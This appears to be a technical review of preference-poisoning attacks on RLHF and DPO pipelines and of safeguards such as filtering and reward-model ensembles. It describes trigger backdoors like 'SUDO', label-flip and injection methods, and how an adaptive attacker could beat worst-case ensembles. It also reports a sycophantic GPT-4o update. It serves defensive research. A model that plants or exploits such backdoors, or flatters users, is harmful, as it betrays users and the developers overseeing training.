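# Reward-modeling safeguards in production RLHF and what their absence means for preference-poisoning studies

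## How preference labels become a reward, and where an attacker can change them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from human comparisons. People compare answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Anyone who can change some of the comparisons can therefore influence how the finished model behaves. Researchers call deliberate changes of this kind preference poisoning.

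Most experiments on preference poisoning use a simple version of RLHF, with one reward model, one unfiltered dataset and one language model optimized against that reward model. Companies that train models for release report that they also average several reward models, score helpfulness and safety separately, add rewards computed from written rules, rescale the scores and filter the data. Developers added most of these steps to handle noisy labels or reward hacking, in which a language model earns reward without doing what anyone wanted. The steps may also stop an attacker, in which case the simpler experiments overstate the danger. Finding out requires following a false label from the person who supplies it to the model that users talk to.

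### The four stages

The usual reference point is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats its recipe as the foundation of the modern method, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes that recipe in detail.

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which only continues text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of good answers so that it learns to respond to requests. For InstructGPT, hired labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts.

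The second stage collects preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected them with a screening test, and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so one dishonest ranking could put 36 false pairs into the data. Because the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, a single reversed label looks much like ordinary disagreement.

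In the third stage the developer trains the reward model, usually by taking the fine-tuned language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

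Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$. For a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Only the difference matters. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and OpenAI used that freedom to shift InstructGPT's rewards so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The quantity to watch is the reward gap, the score of the response that should win minus the score of the one that should lose. A negative gap means that the reward model ranks the two wrongly. The loss contains no term for who supplied a label or why, so a malicious label pulls on the scores exactly as an honest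 one does.

The fourth stage is policy optimization, the policy being the language model in training. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

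The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ it started from, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Humans don't label anything at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts InstructGPT used for it were unlabeled. Unless the developer also fine-tunes the policy on the preference data, a false label can affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

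*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates the exact solution to this objective, in which each response has probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Ideal training therefore multiplies the original odds between any two responses by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

### Two common variants, and the newer recipes

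Some developers replace PPO with best-of-N selection. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The developer can serve that response to the user, or fine-tune the policy on the selected responses and repeat the process.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, removes the reward model altogether. They solve the formula above for the reward, which gives $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and substitute it into the Bradley-Terry loss. The prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs:

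$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

A DPO pipeline has no separate reward score for a developer to average, split, rescale or correct with rules, so of these safeguards, only those that act on the data still apply.

Training recipes have grown longer since 2022. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, with much of the effort going into rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a pipeline that uses only verifiable rewards has no preference labels to poison. But a program can't check safety or tone against a correct answer. Even DeepSeek R1, which popularized verifiable rewards,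 has a final training stage that combines them with reward models trained on preferences.

### Who the attacker is

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, assume a dishonest annotator who writes a harmful request, appends a secret string such as "SUDO", and marks the more harmful of the model's two responses as better. The annotator cannot write the responses. The assumption fits the public Anthropic dataset they used, where the same annotator chose each prompt and ranked the responses. Rando and Tramèr say that splitting these jobs between people would make the process more robust.

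An attacker can also tamper with a public dataset. Preference pairs are expensive to collect, so developers often download them. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who adds newly written pairs to such a dataset but has no control over how the developer uses it. The attacker wants the model to mention a particular name, such as Coca Cola, in a particular tone. In the added pairs, the preferred response mentions the name favourably, and the other is either a response that the original labelers had rejected or one that mentions the same name unfavourably.

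Ordinary users have the least access. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the user controls only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The user asks the model to flip a coin and state a falsehood on heads and the truth on tails, then upvotes the falsehood whenever it comes up. The coin flip makes the model's answers vary. If the model gave the same answer every time, training would have little to reinforce.

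Votes of this kind have been used in production training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which made the model flatter users. No attacker was involved, so the episode is evidence that user votes can influence a production model, but not that an attack through them would work. Users can also reward bad behaviour without intending to poison the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real chat log in which a user gives positive feedback to a response that the model's safety training had failed to prevent.

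| Attacker | Controls the prompt | Controls the responses | Controls the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipper with a fixed dataset | no | no | yes |
| Dishonest annotator | yes | no | yes |
| User giving feedback | yes | only by prompting | yes |
| Contributor to a public dataset | yes | yes | yes |

Label poisoning means reversing the labels of preference pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies the strict version, in which the dataset is fixed and the attacker cannot generate new comparisons. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), the attacker only reverses selected labels, to make the trained model write longer answers. Injection means adding newly written pairs, as in *Best-of-Venom*. For either method, the poisoning rate is the share of preference pairs that the attacker controls.

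A triggered backdoor can use label flips or injection. Unlike other poisoning attacks, it plants a behaviour that appears only when a particular string, the trigger, is present. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the annotator adds the trigger to prompts and reverses their labels. An attacker who can only flip labels would need to use a phrase already in the data as the trigger.

### A worked example

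Suppose a harmful request contains a trigger, and the two candidate responses are a refusal and a harmful answer. The scores below are invented.

| Reward model | Trigger | Refusal | Harmful answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | present or absent | 2.0 | -1.0 | +3.0 |
| Poisoned | absent | 2.0 | -1.0 | +3.0 |
| Poisoned | present | -0.5 | 1.5 | -2.0 |

Rando and Tramèr give their attacker the same goal, which is to make the reward model reverse its ranking of responses when the trigger appears. A developer who tests the poisoned model on prompts without the trigger would see nothing wrong.

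The Bradley-Terry formula also shows why the trigger helps a small attacker so much. If a reward model could fit each kind of comparison separately, the loss would be lowest where the gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of labels for the refusal to labels against it. A gap of +3.0 then corresponds to about 95% of labels favouring the refusal, and reversing a random 5% of all labels would lower it only to about +2.3. A gap of -2.0 requires 88% of labels to favour the harmful answer. No small attacker could achieve that across all harmful requests, but one could achieve it on prompts containing a string that nobody else uses, because the attacker supplies every label there. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores how real reward models generalize between prompts. It still gives a reason to treat deliberate poisoning separately from random annotation errors, as *Robust Direct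 Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) does, since a method that copes well with scattered errors may not cope with concentrated ones.

### Two levels of success

An attack on RLHF can succeed against the reward model and still fail against the policy. Researchers measure success against the reward model by counting how often it misranks test pairs that contain the trigger. To measure success against the policy, they have to prompt it after training and examine its responses.

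A poisoned reward model may not produce a poisoned policy. The trigger must appear in the prompts used to optimize the policy. Rando and Tramèr assume it does, because they reuse the reward model's prompts at that stage. The policy must also sometimes produce the harmful answer, since the reward model can only score what the policy writes. Finally, the KL penalty discourages large changes to the policy.

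Suppose the fine-tuned model in the example has only two responses, refusing nine times in ten and giving the harmful answer otherwise. At $\beta = 1$, ideal training on the clean reward yields more than 99% refusals. Training on the poisoned reward still yields 55% refusals under the trigger, even though the reward model now ranks the pair wrongly. Halving $\beta$ lowers that to 14%. Best-of-N selection with N = 32 returns the harmful answer for 97% of triggered prompts, because the poisoned reward model picks it whenever it appears among the samples. If the model gave the harmful answer only once in a thousand tries, that figure would be 3%. These rough figures are also calculations, not experimental results, but they show how much the effect of the same poisoned reward model depends on the training or selection step that follows.

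Rando and Tramèr needed a much higher poisoning rate to carry the backdoor into the policy than to corrupt the reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap under DPO, even though DPO trains the policy directly on the poisoned pairs. It poisoned 10% of pairs so that a trigger would make two open models, Pythia and Qwen, disparage AI. The learned preference carried over only partly to what the models wrote, and the attack succeeded on 30% of held-out prompts for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

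### Where the safeguards act

Developers can intervene at several points along this path.

- Filtering and relabelling removes suspect preference pairs, or replaces their labels, before reward model training begins.
- Separate reward models split the third stage by criterion, with a harmlessness model that scores safety alone beside one that scores helpfulness, and the developer combines their scores during policy optimization.
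- An ensemble consists of several reward models, trained in the third stage, whose scores the developer combines into one before the policy sees them; weight averaging merges the models' parameters instead.
- A rule-based reward enters during policy optimization, as a score computed from written rules, often by a language model called the grader.
- Reward normalization rescales the scores, for example to zero mean and unit variance, between the reward model and the policy update.

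Of these safeguards, only filtering can keep the triggered pair out of the training data. The others help only if they shrink, outvote or outweigh the gap of -2.0 before the policy trains on it. A safeguard that stops an attacker who doesn't know about it may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the safeguards and designs the poisoned data to survive them.

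## What the poisoning experiments did, and which safeguards they left out

Much of the evidence that false preference labels can change a language model comes from three experiments from 2023 and 2024, each of which followed the poisoned data through to the finished policy. They could borrow little from older work because, as *PoisonBench* (2024) points out, many earlier poisoning methods targeted one downstream task and do not transfer directly to preference data. The policies in the main runs had at most 13 billion parameters, so the results are best read as historical findings. Most of the other studies covered here either analyze mathematically how few labels an attacker needs or attack DPO, and one examines a hostile training platform.

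### Three pipelines

Rando and Tramèr used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's public preference data. They trained reward models on data poisoned with their "SUDO" backdoor, at rates from 0.5% to 10%. After PPO, they scored the policies' answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably, without using a trigger. They tested six names (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, Refugees and Shell) with both sentiments on two datasets, making 24 attacks. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the planted responses, which resemble the originally preferred ones but mention the name. The researchers injected 3,500 pairs (1%) into Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a set of 349,000 pairs derived from Reddit votes, and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) into 44,000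 helpfulness pairs from Anthropic's data. The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, with 3 billion parameters, and the policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion. They optimized the policy with three rounds of best-of-32 selection, fine-tuning it on the selected responses after each round.

The third attack, RankPoison, comes from *RLHFPoison* and aims to make models give longer answers, which cost users more because commercial providers charge by length. The researchers trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 330,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but used only the harmlessness labels. Poisoning 5% of the pairs therefore means reversing about 16,500 labels.

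RankPoison selects those labels in three steps. It starts with the pairs in which the preferred response is the shorter one. From these it keeps the pairs to which a clean reward model assigns the smallest reward gap, up to a quarter of the dataset. It then reverses the labels with the largest difference in length. The middle step has a simple justification. If a pair has reward gap $g$, reversing its label changes the loss by

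$$-\log\sigma(-g) - \big(-\log\sigma(g)\big) = g$$

A pair with a gap near zero takes very little to reverse. The researchers added this step to protect the model's safety training, because a model that suddenly became harmful would attract attention.

### How much poison the reward model needed

Rando and Tramèr measured accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the safer response higher.

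| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Rando and Tramèr's conclusion cites the sharp drop in accuracy at 0.5% poisoning. At that rate, the 7B reward model still ranked the safer response higher in 42.5% of triggered pairs, not far below the 50% expected by chance. A reward model that reversed all its clean rankings would score about 26.7% (100 minus 73.3), and the 7B model approaches that figure only at 4% or 5% poisoning. Half a percent was therefore enough to make the reward model's rankings unreliable under the trigger, but a consistent preference for harmful responses took several times more. Accuracy also reflects only the sign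 of each reward gap, whereas PPO trains the policy on its size.

Choosing the poisoned pairs carefully gave mixed results. Rando and Tramèr let the attacker use a clean reward model to pick the most harmful examples. At a 3% poisoning rate, this made the attack stronger than random selection, lowering triggered accuracy to 29.0% compared with 38.2%. At 0.5%, it made the attack weaker, with triggered accuracy at 49.1% compared with 42.5% for random selection.

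Baumgärtner and colleagues tested whether their poisoned reward models preferred a planted response to the one human raters had originally liked best. Averaged over the names, the models did so in 80% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the tone, although no training pair had compared those two responses. On the Anthropic data, the clean reward model preferred the planted response only 22% of the time, and poisoning raised that to 88%. On SHP, the clean model preferred it 65% of the time even without false labels, perhaps because PaLM 2 wrote more polished text than Reddit users, and poisoning raised that to 90%.

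RankPoison changed its reward model much less. The share of test pairs in which the longer response scored higher rose from 41.5% to 50.2%. Random flips among the eligible pairs raised the share from 41.5% to 46.1%.

In the main runs of all three experiments, the reward models' accuracy on clean comparisons changed by less than two percentage points, so a developer who checked them on ordinary held-out pairs would have seen little sign of the poisoning.

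### What reached the policy

Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared in the policy at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%, for both model sizes. In the sample answers they print, policies from the 4% runs still refuse or dodge triggered requests, and those from the 5% runs mostly go along with them. Yet the reward model had changed very little between the two rates, from 30.4% accuracy to 28.2%. (Every PPO run used a 7B reward model, so the finding that size makes no difference applies to the policy.)

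One likely reason for the jump is that the same prompts were used for reward modelling and PPO, so at a higher poisoning rate the policy also trained on more triggered prompts. Rando and Tramèr partly separated the two effects by running PPO for two epochs at a 3% poisoning rate, so that the policy trained on each triggered prompt twice. The attack then succeeded, though less well than with one epoch at 5%, and they concluded that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. *RLHFPoison* likewise found that longer PPO training made the policy more vulnerable. A finding that an attack needs 5% poisoning therefore depends on how long the developer runs PPO.

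How much data must be poisoned also depends on what the attacker wants. A narrower attack, which poisoned only conversations about murder, worked at a 3% poisoning rate, but the policy rarely extended the behaviour to other harmful topics. The universal attack generalized well, and PPO seems to be the reason. When Rando and Tramèr only fine-tuned models on the same poisoned data, without a reward model, the trigger did not work on unseen topics.

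Rando and Tramèr call a 5% poisoning rate likely impractical. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had shared the labeling equally, 5% would be the entire output of two of them, and 0.5% would be a fifth of one person's work. These figures only illustrate scale, and they assume that nobody compares one contractor's labels with another's.

Rando and Tramèr's clean policy was also a weak test of the attack, because it often answered harmful requests with "Sorry, what?" They describe their pipeline as brittle and prone to collapsing into useless text, and they had to add examples of such text to the reward model's training data as rejected responses. A policy with firmer refusals might have been harder to poison, but the experiment can't show whether that's true.

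Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of test prompts that produced a wanted mention rose over the three rounds and ended at 10% or more. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Favourable mentions were much easier to plant than unfavourable ones. In 10 of the 12 favourable attacks, the name appeared in at least 95% of answers, while five of the unfavourable attacks ended at 3% or less.

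These percentages describe the response that the poisoned reward model ranked highest among the policy's samples. They measure the policy and the reward model together, so a company that served single samples to its users might see fewer planted mentions. A tester would also need only a few conversations to notice the most successful attacks. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that some of their models included the name in nearly every answer, even when it was irrelevant to the prompt.

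RankPoison had subtler effects. The poisoned policy wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73.1% of test prompts, compared with 57.1% after random flips, and its average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, but random flips raised them to 13.7%, so the selection step did protect safety to some extent. The researchers also tried a backdoor triggered by an ordinary word, "How", at the start of a question. Answers were longer on 70.2% of those questions, but also on 54.4% of the others, so the effect extended well beyond the trigger. When the goal was exclamation marks instead of length, the same 5% poisoning rate raised their frequency in the answers from 1.7% to 76.3%. This goal may have been so easy to achieve because a policy can add exclamation marks without producing unfamiliar content.

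### What the attackers were given

Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks for adversarial labels and that the prompts from the preference data are reused during PPO. They state that both assumptions help the attacker and note that both fit the process Anthropic described in 2022.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues also used the dataset's preferred responses for supervised fine-tuning, so the attack could affect the policy directly as well as through the reward model. Planted responses made up 5.1% of the fine-tuning data on SHP and 2.3% on the Anthropic data, so the policy had been trained to mention Coca Cola before the reward model scored it. From their 24 attacks, the researchers estimate that someone who could poison only the reward model would probably fail unless the clean policy already mentioned the target name in more than 5.3% of its samples. Attacks that poisoned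 the fine-tuning data generally succeeded only if the reward model preferred the planted response at least 82.8% of the time, with one exception at 71.4%. Both thresholds are rough, since they come from a handful of names and one pair of models. Still, they mean that the 18 successful attacks don't all show what false labels can do through a reward model alone. When the researchers used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned policy's samples, it selected few planted mentions until they made up a majority.

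The attacker in *RLHFPoison* could read the whole dataset and reverse any label in it, which the researchers describe as a worst case. A single dishonest annotator sees only an assigned batch, and the 5% of pairs that RankPoison would choose are scattered across everyone's batches. The attack also uses a clean reward model, which an outsider would not normally have, but replacing it with a public moderation model made little difference. The poisoned policy still wrote longer answers on 75.7% of prompts.

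Some restrictions made the attack harder. Rando and Tramèr took their comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, whose responses did not come from the models they were attacking, so their annotator could not look for prompts on which those models were weak, as an annotator could during live data collection. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge this limitation, which means that a better attack might need less than 5%.

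*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) assumes a far more powerful attacker, the operator of the training platform. The operator finds the preference pairs on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels before reward model training starts. A developer who filtered the data before handing it over would miss this, because the labels are reversed afterward.

### How few labels could be enough

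An experiment shows what one attack achieved. Three theoretical studies instead examine what the best possible attack would require, and they simplify the models heavily to get an answer.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who injects new preference pairs to force the trained policy close to a chosen target policy. The reward is a linear function of fixed features, and the attacker knows the whole training set-up and can write a pair with any desired difference in features. According to the summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the number of injected pairs must still grow in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. This supports the practice of reporting poison as a percentage. It is less clear how far the result applies to backdoors. The attacker in this analysis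 wants to dictate a complete policy, and so has to overcome the effect of the clean pairs. A backdoor attacker may have much less to overcome, because a rare trigger appears in few or no clean pairs.

Nika and colleagues also compare RLHF with DPO. The farther the target is from the reference policy, the more DPO, compared with RLHF, tends to stay near the reference under attack.

Reversing existing labels is a harder problem for the attacker, who has to make do with the pairs at hand. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, show that a large dataset can nevertheless make it cheap. Suppose the reward is $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $n$ features and training adjusts only the weights $w$. Write $\Delta_i$ for the difference in features between the two responses of pair $i$, and $\theta_i$ for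 the probability that its label favours the first response. Training stops where the gradient of the expected loss is zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\sigma(w^\top \Delta_i) - \theta_i\big)\,\Delta_i = 0$$

The labels enter this equation only through the sum $\sum_i \theta_i \Delta_i$, which is a list of $n$ numbers. Any two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. If the dataset has far more pairs than the reward model has features, a great many sets of labels qualify, and the attacker can look for the one that changes the least. If an existing attack would turn $\theta$ into $\theta^A$, the cheapest equivalent change $\zeta$ solves

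$$\min_{\zeta}\ \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \zeta_i \Delta_i = \sum_i (\theta^A_i - \theta_i)\,\Delta_i$$

with every probability kept between 0 and 1. A standard linear programming solver can handle this. The method can therefore take any label-flipping attack and return a version with the same effect and no more flips, usually fewer. Kusaka and colleagues report that the savings in their experiments were largest where features were few and pairs plentiful, which they regard as the usual situation in practice.

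The derivation lets the attacker adjust label probabilities smoothly, while a real annotator submits one label or the other. It also holds the features fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network, so that the features themselves change in response to the labels. And it involves a single reward model. An attacker who wanted to steer several reward models with different features to the same target would face one set of equations for each, which would leave less room to economize. (This last point is an inference from the equations.)

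Kusaka and colleagues group experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025) with RankPoison as the closest earlier work. They say these studies cover attackers with and without inside knowledge of the victim's models, and find that existing defences give limited protection.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* does a similar analysis for DPO, using a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalizing term. Reversing the label of pair $i$ then shifts the gradient of the loss by $\pm\beta$ times the pair's difference in features, regardless of the policy's current parameters. The attacker can therefore compute all of these vectors in advance and look for a small set that adds up to the required shift. Features have length at most 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and a shift of length $G$ needs at least $G/(2\beta)$ flips.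 When the individual vectors are short and point in different directions, a defender can use the same reasoning to prove that no attack with a given number of flips can work.

Its experiments are much smaller than the theory might suggest. On subsets of SHP, the researchers tested 7 flips among 50 pairs (14%) and 10 among 401 (2.5%). They chose the flips first, calculated the shift those flips would cause, and then used their algorithms to recover the flips from the shift. In a direct comparison on 50 pairs, both algorithms found all 7 flips, the faster one in about a seventh of a millisecond, and retraining did move the policy away from the clean one. So an attacker can find a good set of flips quickly, at least in small cases where one exists. The experiments don't test whether one exists for a target that an attacker would actually want, which is computationally hard to determine in general.

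### Attacks without a reward model

Other studies have poisoned DPO and related methods in more realistic settings. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) is, by its own description, partly a study of label flipping on DPO. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied Rando and Tramèr's backdoor to four preference-training methods (DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO) and questioned how robust they are. The BenchDoor attack described earlier is another example.

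These results provide little evidence about most of the safeguards. Filtering is the only one a DPO pipeline could have included, so the lack of an ensemble in a DPO experiment is not an omission.

### Which safeguards the pipelines contained

The tables below cover the three full RLHF experiments and the small DPO experiment. "Absent" means that the developer could have used the safeguard in that pipeline, but the researchers ran the attack without it. For RLHF, every safeguard would also be marked "absent" in the theoretical analyses by Nika and colleagues and by Kusaka and colleagues, because they assume one learned reward and training on all the labels received.

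*RLHFPoison* tested one defence after its main runs, a filter that discards the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss. The filter weakened the attack but did not stop it. The same study trained a harmlessness reward model but not the helpfulness model usually paired with it. Rando and Tramèr included helpfulness data in one run, but they still trained a single reward model on the mixture.

Normalization is the hardest column to fill in. Best-of-N selection depends only on which response scores highest, and rescaling all the scores from one reward model to zero mean and unit variance doesn't change which response that is, so normalization could not have affected *Best-of-Venom*. It is less clear whether the two PPO experiments normalized rewards. Their printed objectives pass the reward to PPO without rescaling it, but PPO software often normalizes rewards or related quantities internally,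 which a printed objective might not show.

| Study | Policy | Attack | Poisoning rate | Main result for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, PPO | Trigger added to prompts, labels reversed | 0.5% to 10% | Universal backdoor from 5% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XXL, best-of-32 | Injected pairs that promote or disparage a name | 1% and 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks reached at least 10% wanted mentions |
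| *RLHFPoison* | LLaMA-7B, PPO | Selected label flips | 5% in main runs | Longer answers on 73.1% of prompts |
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* | Log-linear policy, DPO | Calculated label flips | 14% and 2.5% of small subsets | Policy close to a target built to be reachable |

| Study | Filtering or relabelling | Separate reward models | Ensemble | Rule-based reward | Normalization |
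|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | absent | absent | absent | absent | unclear |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | absent | absent | absent | absent | not applicable |
| *RLHFPoison* | absent in main runs, one filter tested | absent, harmlessness model only | absent | absent | unclear |
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* | absent | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |

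## Reward model ensembles and weight averaging

Researchers proposed reward model ensembles to counter reward hacking, reasoning that a policy that exploits a flaw in one reward model probably hasn't found the same flaw in all of them. But every member trained on a dataset with false labels is trained on those same labels. So the rule for combining the scores matters less than whether any member was trained without the false labels.

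### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules. For $k$ reward models with scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, these are the mean, the worst case and an uncertainty-penalized mean:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y), \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

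The constant $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement between members lowers the score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses the term pessimism for assigning a lower reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median of the members' scores and a penalty that subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance.

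The median and the minimum need some preparation. The Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the difference between two scores, so each reward model can settle on its own zero point for each prompt. If one clean member happened to score every response five points lower than the others did, the mean gap would be unaffected, but the minimum would always come from that member. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term to the training loss,

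$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathcal{L} + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite values and so gives all members roughly the same zero point.

In the worked example, a clean reward model gives the refusal 2.0 and the harmful answer -1.0, while a poisoned one gives them -0.5 and 1.5 when the trigger is present. The scores sum to 1.0 in both cases, so the two models share a zero point. Take five members, $m$ of them poisoned. The mean gap is

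$$\frac{3(5-m) - 2m}{5} = 3 - m$$

and the other rules give the following.

| Poisoned members | Mean gap | Median gap | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| 1 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | -2.0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | -1.0 | -2.0 | +0.5 |
| 5 | -2.0 | -2.0 | -2.0 |

With three poisoned members, the mean scores the refusal and the harmful answer equally, and with four it favours the harmful answer. The worst-case rule still favours the refusal with four, because the refusal's lowest score is -0.5 and the harmful answer's lowest score, from the one clean member, is -1.0. Under the idealized training used earlier ($\beta = 1$ and a starting policy that refuses nine times in ten), four poisoned members would leave a refusal rate of 94% with the worst-case rule, 77% with the mean and 55% with the median. With all five poisoned, every rule gives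 the same 55% as a single poisoned reward model.

The worst-case rule does well here only because the poisoned gap is smaller than the clean one. If the attacker instead achieves a gap of -4.0, with scores of -1.5 for the refusal and 2.5 for the harmful answer, the single poisoned member sets the ensemble's score for the refusal at -1.5. The harmful answer's score stays at -1.0, so the ensemble prefers it even though four of the five members are clean. The mean gap in the same case is +1.6, so averaging would still favor the refusal. The worst-case rule does protect against a member that overestimates a reward, which is how Coste and colleagues justify it. But a poisoned member also underestimates the refusal's reward, and taking the minimum passes that error on in full. An attacker may be able to enlarge the gap by adding more poisoned examples, since Rando and Tramèr report that these make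 reward models more confident.

The uncertainty penalty does nothing for this pair. Clean and poisoned members differ by 2.5 on the refusal and by 2.5 on the harmful answer, so the penalty lowers both scores equally and the gap stays at $3 - m$. The same thing happens with any two responses whose scores have the same sum in every member, which is what the extra term in the loss encourages. The penalty could still help indirectly if the policy sometimes writes a third kind of answer that all members score alike, such as a bland change of subject, because that answer would lose nothing. (All of these figures follow from the invented scores. No experiment produced them.)

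### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models costs about five times as much as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid most of that cost by fine-tuning several reward models and then averaging their parameters into a single model:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

According to *WARM*, averaging the parameters of reward models works because fine-tuned models that share the same pretraining remain linearly mode connected, meaning roughly that models on a straight line between them in parameter space also perform well. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) explains that the members start from the same model and differ in their training hyperparameters.

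A rough calculation connects the merged model to the ensembles above. If fine-tuning moves each member only a short distance $\delta_i$ from the shared starting point $\theta_0$, its score is approximately

$$r(x,y;\theta_0 + \delta_i) \approx r(x,y;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta r(x,y;\theta_0)\cdot\delta_i$$

and averaging the $\delta_i$ gives approximately the same result as averaging the scores. Under this approximation a weight-averaged model in the example would have a gap of about $3 - m$, just like the mean. It would offer no way to take a median or penalize disagreement, because after merging there is only one score. The approximation leaves out nonlinear effects, though, and a backdoor may depend on exactly those, since the trigger has to interact with the rest of the prompt. Merging could weaken a trigger more than the calculation suggests, or less.

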